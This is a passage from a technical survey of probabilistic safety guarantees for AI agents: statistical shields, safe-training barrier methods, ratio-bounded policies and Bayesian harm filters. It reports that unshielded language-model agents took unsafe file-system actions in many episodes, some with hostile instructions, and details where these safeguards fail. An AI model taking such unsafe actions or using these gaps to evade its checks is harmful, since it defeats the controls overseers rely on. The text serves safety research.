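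| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk | Data sets where the certificate was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 100 of 100 |

With 100 successes out of 100, the rate of false certificates is below 3% at 95% confidence, which is within the permitted 5%. The true risk rose with more data because the confidence sets shrank, so the algorithm could permit more moves and still meet the risk level.

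The main drawback was how much the shield restricted the agent. The shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the available state–action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if it had used all the samples instead of only the first 672 for each pair. A competent agent could still go around the block without attempting a forbidden move, but an agent with less predictable tasks might be more constrained.

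### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The second environment was a simulated file system with four facts and six actions, including HALT. The agent had to make an authorised change to a protected file within 10 calls. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never took either of the two routes to harm. They built five shields from these logs and tested each against an adversary. The table shows averages over 200 repetitions.

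| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats observed frequencies as exact (plug-in) | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the scripted agent | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in method assigned the harmful results zero probability because they had never occurred, so it certified zero risk and permitted everything. The adversary then caused harm in every repetition. The engineer who certified the robot beside the ledge after 1,000 clean moves made the same mistake. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a milder form of this error in their 2026 tests, where shields built from point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Shields built from confidence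 sets met it, although in some tasks the smallest samples gave sets so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, so these tests could not detect rare failures.

Baheri and Wei's shield needed to forbid only about four of the 96 pairs. It treats an untested call as having its worst listed result, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents. But the designer still has to know which accidents are possible. If the harmful results had been left off the list, this method would have wrongly certified zero risk, as the plug-in method did.

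### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then replaced the scripted agent with language models and left the shield unchanged. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, each at two randomness settings. The models read the full transcript but never saw the facts. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the software blocked it and asked again, and after four refusals in a row it ended the episode. Each of the seven agents, including the scripted one, ran 150 episodes, some of which contained hostile instructions. The table shows five of the agents.

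| Agent | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Task success without shield | Task success with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
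| 7 billion parameters, some randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the average unsafe rate of the seven agents is therefore at most 0.29%. The upper bound for any one agent is 2%, because each agent ran only 150 episodes.

The shield made the 3-billion-parameter model much more successful. This model tended to change file permissions before it had confirmation for the task. When the software blocked the call and prompted the model again, it got the confirmation. The smallest model, run without randomness, always began with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

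These runs provide little evidence about the statistical part of the method. A certified risk of 0 suggests that the few forbidden pairs blocked every route to harm on the designer's list. If so, no agent could have caused harm, whatever the exact probabilities. The experiment mainly checks that the facts and the blocking software work with real language models, while the grid experiment tests the statistics.

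### When the facts leave something out

Suppose a mail server suspends an account after its tenth message in an hour, but the facts don't include the number of messages. Two transcripts can then have the same facts and different probabilities for the next result, which violates the first assumption. Baheri and Wei allow for such violations with a margin η, the largest distance between the next-state distributions of any two transcripts with the same facts. Every confidence set then gets a radius of β + η, and the certified risk rises by at most

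Tη/2

Under this formula, the certified risk of 0.072 on the grid stays within the limit of 0.10 only if η is at most 0.0035. This means the rest of the transcript must change the probability of a slip by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Baheri and Wei looked for violations by testing whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as on the current state and call. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact used to record confirmation, the test found a dependence in four of seven pairs, so it can show that a set of facts is inadequate.

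The test can't show that the facts are adequate. It covers only pairs that appear often in the logs, which excludes the dangerous calls that a competent agent never makes. It also looks back only one state, so it could miss the message count. Looking back further requires more data, and when Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, the grid had no pairs left with enough data to test.

The test is also too imprecise to confirm a margin as small as 0.0035. The largest difference it measured on the grid was 0.14, which is within what chance alone would produce. With η set to 0.14, the formula's upper limit on the increase in certified risk is 1.12, which makes the bound vacuous but overstates the actual increase. With β + η at about 0.30, the sets would be slightly smaller than those from 3,000 episodes, which gave a certified risk of 0.189. A direct calculation would therefore probably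 give a similar figure, still well above 0.10.

If the test reveals a missing fact, the designer can add it, but should then compute the certificate from fresh logs, because the theorem allows the shield, but not the choice of facts, to depend on the data.

Software may also get the facts wrong. A program can read file permissions directly, but determining whether a document contains personal data takes judgement. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield in which a language model extracts facts from free text, and any extraction error becomes an error in the state. Ray (2026) therefore reserves the word "certified" in *What Can Be Enforced?* for guarantees that assume the facts are correct or state their assumptions about probability.

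*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates with a classifier's probabilities instead of converting them to true or false. In one example, a classifier gives two messages a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. A true-or-false system with a 50% cut-off would treat both as harmless, but the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%, depending on how the two are related. The paper's method computes an upper bound that holds however the messages are related, though it still requires correct limits on the classifier's error rate.

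### From 96 pairs to a real system

Both of Baheri and Wei's environments are tiny, and each extra fact can double the number of states. With ten facts and six actions, there could be 6,144 state-action pairs. Collecting 672 samples of each would take more than four million logged calls, even if the agent spread them evenly. Many combinations of facts may be impossible, which would reduce the number, but a real agent also has far more than six tools.

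The largest language model in the tests has 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models behind commercial agents. The theorem covers every policy, so it applies to models of any size as long as its assumptions hold. A more capable model may break those assumptions by using a tool in a way the designer didn't foresee, such as deleting a file with a command recorded in the facts as harmless. The theorem would then not apply, even with the shield in place.

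## Keeping every policy safe during training

Baheri and Wei's shield blocks dangerous calls from any language model, so the model can change freely. But when a language model writes replies to people, its own policy may be the only safeguard, and training changes that policy hundreds or thousands of times. People also read and judge replies from the intermediate versions, so those versions need to be safe too.

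The horizon in guarantees for this setting is the number of policy updates. The theorem states that, with high probability, every policy tried during training meets its constraints, most of which limit an expected cost.

### A barrier around the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers models that learn from people's judgements of their replies. The aim is to make the replies as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmlessness score above a limit. A policy's margin is its average harmlessness score minus the limit, so a policy is safe if its margin is positive.

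The usual approach, called primal-dual, puts a price on violations and raises it for as long as the policy violates the limit. The policy can then be unsafe for many updates before the price is high enough to bring it back. Chen and colleagues instead maximise

helpfulness + η · log(margin)

with one logarithm for each constraint. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, and the designer chooses its weight η. This barrier applies to whole policies, unlike the stochastic barrier functions for random dynamics, which apply to states. The direction of each update is

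gradient of helpfulness + η · (gradient of margin) / margin

With η = 0.1, the constraint's weight is 0.2 when the margin is 0.5 and 10 when the margin is 0.01. The update therefore moves mostly away from the limit when the policy is close to it.

The algorithm estimates the scores from raters' answers about whether a reply meets the harmlessness requirement. A formula, assumed to be known, converts the share of positive answers into a score. Under the most common formula, a share of 50% puts the reply exactly at the limit, and 62% puts it about 0.49 above the limit.

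To estimate the gradients, the algorithm makes small random changes to the policy's parameters and asks raters to compare replies from the original and changed versions. The guarantee also has to cover the changed versions, because people see their replies. Earlier methods changed the parameters in one random direction for all the comparisons in an update. The resulting estimate is right on average but can be far off in any single update. Chen and colleagues draw a new direction for each comparison, so the errors average out within the update.

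### Why one update cannot cross the limit

Before each update, the algorithm subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin. Call the result a. The algorithm also calculates an upper limit r on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the update, and it uses a known limit M on how fast that rate can itself change. An update of length x then reduces the margin by at most rx + Mx²/2. The algorithm restricts x to at most

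a / (√(Ma) + 2r)

With a = 0.2, r = 1 and M = 5, the update is at most 0.067 long and reduces the margin by at most 0.078. For any values, the reduction is at most a/2. If the estimates are accurate, the true margin is at least a, so the policy is still safe after the update.

This alone would let the margin shrink towards zero. Ten updates that each used up half of it would leave only about 0.1% of it, which no realistic number of judgements could measure accurately enough. Chen and colleagues therefore prove that no margin falls below a floor of cη. When a margin becomes small enough, its term dominates the update, and the product of all the small margins stops falling. Chen and colleagues also keep the random changes small enough that every changed version has a margin of at least half this floor.

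The proof assumes that near the limit some direction always improves all the tight constraints at once, at some minimum rate. This assumption could fail if, for example, every change that made replies less toxic also made them more deceptive.

The floor can be extremely low. For m constraints,

c = (3/2) · (ℓ / (18mL))^m

where ℓ is the minimum rate of improvement and L is the fastest rate at which a margin can change. Even in the best case, where ℓ = L, c is 0.083 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three. With η = 0.1 and three constraints, the proof guarantees a margin of only about one millionth, and the estimates have to be more accurate than that.

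### From one update to a whole training run

An update with m constraints uses 2m + 1 estimates, which are one gradient for helpfulness and a gradient and a margin for each constraint. Each estimate gets a failure probability of δ/(2m + 1), so all of them are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. By the union bound, every policy in a run of T updates is safe with probability at least

1 − Tδ

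For a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates, δ must be 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. With three constraints, each estimate has a failure probability of about 0.000007.

Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 takes only about 2.2 times as many samples per update. But the number of judgements needed to get close to the best safe policy grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many.

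Chen and colleagues note that this leading term doesn't depend on d, the number of parameters being trained. But their formula has a second term that grows with d⁵. Ignoring constants, the second term is larger unless the gap is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 with only eight parameters.

### Tests with simulated raters

Chen and colleagues compared their method with an existing primal-dual method. The first tests used an artificial problem with six states and three constraints, and ran for 2,000 updates. In the last test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 300 updates.

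| Test | Unsafe policies, barrier | Unsafe policies, primal-dual | Lowest margin, barrier | Lowest margin, primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, little noise | 0% | 66.6% | 0.052 | −0.118 |
| Artificial problem, more noise | 0% | 68.9% | 0.048 | −0.179 |
| Language model | 0% | 43.5% | 0.025 | −0.51 |

The barrier method raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94. The primal-dual method still averaged 2.86 when only its safe policies were counted.

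Chen and colleagues simulated all the raters in these tests, using scores from two other models in the language-model test. They froze the language model and trained only eight added parameters. Even so, their batch sizes imply about 157 million answers per run, more than any team could collect from human raters.

The theorem doesn't appear to cover the tests either. In the artificial problem with little noise, the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. By the theorem's formula, the allowance for sampling error alone would be about 60, even with δ = 0.05 per update, because when nearly all raters agree, a tiny change in the share of positive answers corresponds to a large change in the score. Subtracting 60 would have made the margin negative, so the algorithm could not have taken its first step. The tests must therefore have used much smaller allowances, much as Turchetta and colleagues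 fixed β at 2 for the Mars rover.

### What slack costs

All these methods need a safe starting policy, and how quickly they can learn depends on its slack, which is how far inside the limit it is. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of slack for agents that pursue several goals at once under limits on expected cost.

Their learner knows one safe policy and its cost. At the start of each episode, it runs this policy with probability ψ and a new policy otherwise. It calculates the highest cost of the new policy that is compatible with the data so far, and if this exceeds the limit, it sets

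ψ = (highest cost − limit) / (highest cost − cost of safe policy)

The average cost over both possibilities is then within the limit. Suppose an episode has 20 steps that each cost at most 1, the limit is 10, and the new policy might cost up to 16. The table shows the effect of the slack.

| Cost of the safe policy | Slack | Probability of running the safe policy | Episodes to measure its cost, if unknown | Learning episodes needed, relative to the first row |
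|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 50% | about 1,400 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 67% | about 5,700 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 86% | about 51,000 | about 1,300 |

The fourth column applies if the learner knows that the policy is safe but does not know its cost. The learner then has to run the policy for a number of episodes that grows with 1/slack². The figures assume 100,000 episodes in total and δ = 0.05.

The last column follows from the theorem on performance. The gap to the best safe policy is at most proportional to

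(d² / slack²) / √(number of episodes)

where d is the highest possible cost of an episode. Halving the slack quadruples this gap, and it takes 16 times as many episodes to bring it back down. These are upper bounds, so a learner may need far fewer episodes in practice.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that the learner runs has an expected cost within the limit. However, the theorem treats the random choice between the old and new policies as part of a single policy. In the first row, half of the episodes use a new policy that may have an expected cost of 16, over the limit of 10. In the first episode, the new policy acts at random, and the learner runs it with probability 37.5%.

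If the learner doesn't know any safe policy, it first has to find one, and it may violate the limit while it searches. Li and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training continues, and that every policy after the search is safe. The length of the search also grows with 1/slack², where slack now refers to the slack of the safest policy available.

### Humanoid robots and a drone

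*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) takes a guarantee over training updates and applies it to neural networks that control real robots. It extends the method of *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, which required unbiased estimates that standard training algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) don't provide.

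The method works like a filter on updates. PPO proposes a change to the network, and the method checks it against the inequality

αV + (gradient of V) · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

Here V is the estimated cost minus its limit, ξ is the direction of the change, and α and β are settings. If the estimated cost is well below its limit, V is strongly negative and most changes pass. If a change fails, the method replaces it with the closest one that passes.

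The main safety result is that, over K updates with step size h, with probability at least 1 − Kδ,

V after t updates ≤ (1 − αh)^t · V at the start + (1 − (1 − αh)^t) · c̄

for every t up to K. The number c̄ combines the sampling error with the bias of the estimates. If the first policy is safe, later policies may exceed the limit by up to c̄, so a designer who wants no violation has to tighten the limit by that amount. If the first policy is unsafe, its violation shrinks with each update until it is close to c̄. More data reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

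The confidence falls linearly with the number of updates. With δ = 0.00005, it is 95% for 1,000 updates, 70% for 6,000 and 60% for 8,000, and it reaches zero at 20,000. The humanoid robot's training runs had between about 6,000 and 8,000 updates, judging by their total simulated steps.

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, then transferred the policies to the real robot without further training. For squatting, the robot had to keep its base at least 40 centimetres above the ground. With the new method, it learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which it did not do with plain PPO. In walking, the new method led to far fewer violations than PPO and eventually to similar rewards.

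In the squatting task, the method was also safer than two established algorithms that limit expected cost. PPO with an added penalty for violations did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which varied greatly between tasks.

They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The violation rate stayed low throughout training, and the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. However, all the training took place in simulation, where a violation does no damage, and only the finished policies were tested on real robots.

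Mestres and colleagues state that the experiments did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions:

- The runs used fewer simulated episodes per update than the theorem requires.
- They did not satisfy the condition on the step size.
- The estimates were biased by standard shortcuts in PPO, and no tight limit on this bias is known.
- In the crawling task, the height limit became stricter during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed limit.

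They also describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed. For the squatting network, which has more than 160,000 parameters, the theorem would require about 800 million episodes per update for 95% confidence over the run, if no entry in a gradient estimate exceeded 1 and the allowed sampling error were 0.1. The actual runs used far less data, with 4,096 parallel simulations that each covered about half a second of motion between updates.

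The link between cost and probability is also weak. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of an unsafe episode directly, but learning tended to stall. They instead limited an expected cost, which would keep the humanoid's risk to at most 10% if all steps counted equally. But they also weighted each step 1% less than the one before, so the last step of a 500-step episode counts for less than 1% of the first. With this discounting, their own formula raises the upper limit on the risk from 10% to about 300%, which guarantees nothing.

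### Bounding a new policy by a tested one

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, avoid a loss of confidence with each update by comparing every new policy with one that has already been tested. They run a base policy many times and use the results to calculate an upper limit ε_base on its risk. A new policy may then make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does:

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the base policy) ≤ α

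The probability of a particular trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the start, each action and each result. The start and the results depend only on the world, so they are the same for both policies. Over T steps, the new policy can therefore make any trajectory at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the unsafe trajectories gives

risk of new policy ≤ ε_base · α^T

The designer needs no model of the world. Statistical error comes only from testing the base policy, so if that test's result is correct, the bound holds for every policy within the ratio, however many updates training takes. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. The table uses ε_base = 0.009, the value from the experiment.

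| Largest ratio α | Risk limit, 21 steps | Risk limit, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 1.05 | 2.5% | 118% (vacuous) |
| 1.12 | 9.7% | vacuous |
| 1.25 | 98% | vacuous |

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues tested the base policy in about 10,000 episodes. To keep T small, they let the robot choose an action only a tenth as often as usual and limited episodes to 21 steps. They then trained new policies to reach the goal faster. At each step, the software replaced the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that satisfied the ratio limit.

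With α = 1.12, the average successful episode became 2% shorter, while the guaranteed limit on risk rose from 0.9% to about 10%. The real risk rose much less, if at all. The upper limit on risk calculated from 1,000 test episodes at each setting stayed at about 2.5% as α rose to 1.25. For policies trained under the ratio constraint, it was still about 2.5% at α = 100, where episodes were 14% shorter. A policy trained without the constraint and restricted only afterwards tended to drive through the hazard at α = 100. The guaranteed limit is so loose because it assumes that at every step the new policy favours the actions that lead to harm.

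The ratio also requires a base policy that acts partly at random. If the base policy never takes a particular action, no new policy may take it either. The new policy must be less random than the base policy, so a cautious and predictable base policy leaves almost no room for improvement.

A designer could make larger changes by testing an improved policy in new episodes and then using it as the next base policy. Each test adds a chance of error, so a long series of tests needs a limit on the total chance of error.

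### One error budget for many modifications

The Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) applies such a budget to programs that modify themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine (2003) rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Systems that learn from noisy data can't produce such proofs, so the statistical version accepts a modification only if a test on the data shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the modified program performs better than the old one.

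The budget limits the total probability of accepting a change that isn't an improvement. For a budget of 5% over 1,000 tests, each test could have a failure probability of 0.00005, as in the barrier method. If the number of tests is unknown, the k-th test could have a failure probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The total then never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are, but the failure probability for the 1,000th test can be only about 0.00000005.

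This limits errors in judging performance, but not the probability of harm. A modification might improve the average score and cause a catastrophe in one run out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 runs would contain no catastrophe about 90% of the time, so the modification could pass. Even if the score includes harm, a large gain elsewhere can outweigh a small increase in risk.

A separate safety test could require every new version's risk to stay below a fixed limit. For a limit of 1% and a failure probability of 0.00005, each modification would need about 985 runs without an unsafe event, or nearly a million runs for 1,000 modifications. Those runs would also have to happen somewhere harmless, such as a simulator, because the new version has no guarantee until it passes.

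## A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

A designer can check each action just before the agent takes it, instead of testing each new policy. A filter estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. But past data usually fit several explanations of how the world works, and these may imply different probabilities of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the true probability of harm that does not require knowing which explanation is right.

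The bound doesn't require a Markov decision process. An explanation can use the whole history, so the designer, unlike Baheri and Wei, doesn't have to reduce a transcript to a few facts. But the bound does assume realizability, meaning that the true explanation is among those the filter considers.

### Theories and their weights

A theory here is a complete probabilistic model of what the agent observes. Given everything seen so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation. The designer lists the theories and gives each one a prior, which is its weight before any data arrive. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory gave the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The new weight is the theory's posterior.

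Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, and Bengio and colleagues leave its definition to the designer.

Suppose there are three theories about the robot beside the ledge, and it has made 100 moves without a slip.

| Slip probability per move | Prior | Posterior after 100 clean moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 71% |
| 1% | 33% | 29% |
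| 5% | 33% | 0.5% |

The posterior-weighted average risk of the next move is 0.38%, which is too low if the 1% theory is true. The most pessimistic theory gives 5%, which can't be too low if one of the three theories is true, but the data have almost ruled that theory out.

Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic theory in a credible set, which leaves out very unlikely theories. The designer chooses a cut-off α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. With α = 0.016, the theory that gives a 5% risk drops out and the filter puts the risk at 1%.

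### Why the true theory stays in the set

If the observations are independent, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior. The filter can then use whichever theory has the highest product of posterior and harm probability, because a theory with a smaller posterior can have the highest product only if it assigns harm a higher probability than the true theory does. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes. An agent's observations also depend on its earlier choices, so they are rarely independent.

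For data that are not independent, the proof tracks W, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. W is large when the data have made the true theory look implausible. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory says it lands heads 90% of the time. If both theories have a prior of 50%, W starts at 2. After heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 36% and W rises to 2.8. After tails, the posterior rises to 83% and W falls to 1.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average of W after the flip is still 2.

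The same holds in general. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to an observation z, and let m(z) be the average probability over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. By Bayes' rule,

new W = W · m(z) / p(z)

Since z occurs with probability p(z), the p(z) cancels when we average over the possible observations. This leaves W times the sum of m(z), and that sum is at most 1. W is therefore a supermartingale, like the sequences in Murali and colleagues' proof.

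By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that isn't expected to rise. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of multiplying by k, an investor could buy now, sell at that point and make a profit on average. With k = 1/δ, the inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

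posterior of the true theory ≥ δ · (its prior), at all times

Now suppose that α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory. The combined posterior in the definition of the credible set can't exceed 1, so the true theory always makes the cut-off. The most pessimistic theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the credible set

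for every action at every time. The failure parameter δ covers misleading observations, and it covers all of them at once, however long the agent runs.

In the ledge example, δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If the 5% theory were true, the robot would still make 100 clean moves 0.6% of the time, and the filter would then wrongly exclude that theory, which is one of the failures that δ allows for.

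### Why many theories make the filter cautious

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The credible set then starts with all 1,024 theories, so the filter blocks an action if it is too dangerous under even one of them. A theory drops out only when its posterior falls below about 1/20,000 of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it.

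The evidence for this can take a while to collect. Suppose two theories disagree by 1 about the average reward of an action, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The agent typically has to take the action about 20 times before the false theory is 20,000 times less likely than the true one. If the false theory predicts harm, the filter may never let the agent take the action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need a credible set. The bound is the highest product of a theory's posterior and the harm probability it predicts, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With 1,024 theories, this division multiplies the product by about 20,000. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts a 1% risk is then enough to raise the bound to about 2, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

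### The exploding bandit

To test the filters, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The bandit had 10 arms, each with 10 yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features added 1 to an arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists served as a theory. Every reward also included random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

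The bandit exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, and an explosion ended the episode and counted as a death. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The agent chose arms at random but favoured those it expected to give higher rewards. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, or ended early if the filter rejected every arm.

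Bengio and colleagues compared four filters over 10,000 episodes. Each blocked an arm if its estimated risk exceeded a rejection threshold C.

| Filter | Estimate of the risk | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | risk under the true theory | near zero at low C, frequent at C = 10% | generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | average over all theories | zero at low C, frequent at higher C | generally lower than with the cheating filter |
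| Credible set, α near 0 | most pessimistic of many theories | few, even at higher C | low, because it blocked almost every arm |
| Credible set, α near 1 | most pessimistic of very few theories | frequent | higher up to a point, but early deaths reduced it at C = 10% |
| Rule for independent data | theory with the highest product of posterior and risk | few | low |

With α in the middle of the range, the credible-set filter performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem probably doesn't cover those settings, because it guarantees a valid bound with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative for α above about 0.001. At the smaller values of α that it covers, the filter blocked almost everything.

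In another test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms uniformly at random, with no filter and no deaths, and compared the credible-set estimates with the true risks. The estimates were too low less often than the theorem allows. But with a large α, they were usually too low for arms that were 50% likely to explode. The overall rate stayed within the bound because underestimates were rarer for less dangerous arms, where they matter less.

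The experiment also favoured the posterior average, because the computer drew each hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The average is then correct across many episodes, although it can be wrong in any one of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor that averages the risk over all plausible theories, which avoids much of the excess caution. In a real application, however, the world is not drawn from the designer's prior, so the average is not guaranteed to be correct even across many episodes.

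### From one action to a whole episode

The cheating filter knew the exact risk of every arm and still led to many deaths at C = 10%. The reason is that C limits the risk of one action, and the risk accumulates. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

To keep the risk of harm over an episode at 5%, the limit per step has to be about 0.2%. The agent can then use only arms whose average reward is at least 2.9 below the explosion threshold, compared with at least 1.3 below it when the limit is 10%.

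As with Baheri and Wei's certificate, δ adds to this risk. To keep the total at 5%, the designer could set δ to 2.5% and the limit per step to 0.1%, which also means halving α.

A fixed limit per step leaves some of the allowed risk unused when the agent takes safer actions. The filter could instead keep a risk budget for the episode and subtract the estimated risk of each action it accepts, much as the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does. By the union bound, the chance of harm during the episode would then be at most the budget plus δ. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this, but their theorem makes it possible because a single δ covers every estimate.

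### Does realizability assume what the theorem should prove?

In the bandit, the true theory was always on the list. A designer can't check this for an agent that works on the open internet. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the theorem is therefore circular. To know that the list contains the true theory, a designer would have to show that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to establish. The text is an unsigned draft that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models. It has no authority, but its argument is worth answering.

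Logically, the charge is overstated, because assuming realizability doesn't determine which theory is true or which actions are safe. In the bandit, it leaves 1,024 possibilities open, and the theorem uses this assumption and the data to bound the risk of each arm. All the other guarantees also rest on assumptions about the world, such as a known Lipschitz constant or a complete list of results.

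The objection is much stronger in practice. An engineer may be able to judge how steeply Martian terrain can change, but no comparable knowledge would show that a list of theories contains a correct model of everything an agent might encounter. A co-author largely concedes this in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), agreeing that the hard part is to build a system that can infer the right posterior and estimate harm. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

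In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that a neural network's estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computation, without more data. But if the true theory isn't among those considered, the exact posterior can be wrong too, and more computation won't correct that.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by including every theory that anyone could write down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a proposed AI system that makes predictions but has no goals. It still assumes that some theory is correct, and defends this by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which can express every known scientific model. However, it proves safety relative to the posterior, not the true world, and leaves open whether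 the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. LawZero, the organisation behind the proposal, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee".

Such a broad list would also make the credible-set filter extremely cautious. The prior would have to give less weight to longer theories, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true theory of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The credible set could then include short theories that fit all the data but predict disaster from any action the agent has never tried.

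The agent can't disprove such a theory without trying the action. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The mentor-based theorem in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

### When every theory is wrong

Bengio and colleagues describe a partial fallback for cases where the truth is missing from the list of theories, contrary to the claim in the draft that the bound has no approximate version for such cases. If the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. Relative entropy is small if a theory gives the actual observations nearly as much probability, on average, as the truth does.

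The theories that remain as data accumulates can still underestimate the probability of harm. Suppose the robot's true slip probability is 2%, while the list still contains only 0.1%, 1% and 5%. By relative entropy, 1% is closer to the truth than 5% is. As the log grows, the 5% theory will drop out, and the filter will estimate the risk at 1%, half its true value.

The error can be much larger if harm is rare. Suppose that at each step an indicator light is on with probability 50%, and harm occurs independently with probability 0.1%. Theory A is right about the light but assigns harm a probability of only 0.001%. Theory B is right about harm but assigns a probability of 60% to the light being on. The relative entropy is about 0.004 for A and 0.020 for B, because every step provides evidence about the light, while harm occurs on average only once in 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, A will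 almost certainly have nearly all of the posterior, and the filter's risk estimate will be a hundred times too low.

Bengio and colleagues also give an example where the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the prior gives weight to only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. The two theories are equally close to the truth, so the posterior keeps swinging from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other. If heads were harmful and had a probability of 60% under one theory and 40% under the other, the filter would repeatedly estimate the risk at 40% when it is 50%.

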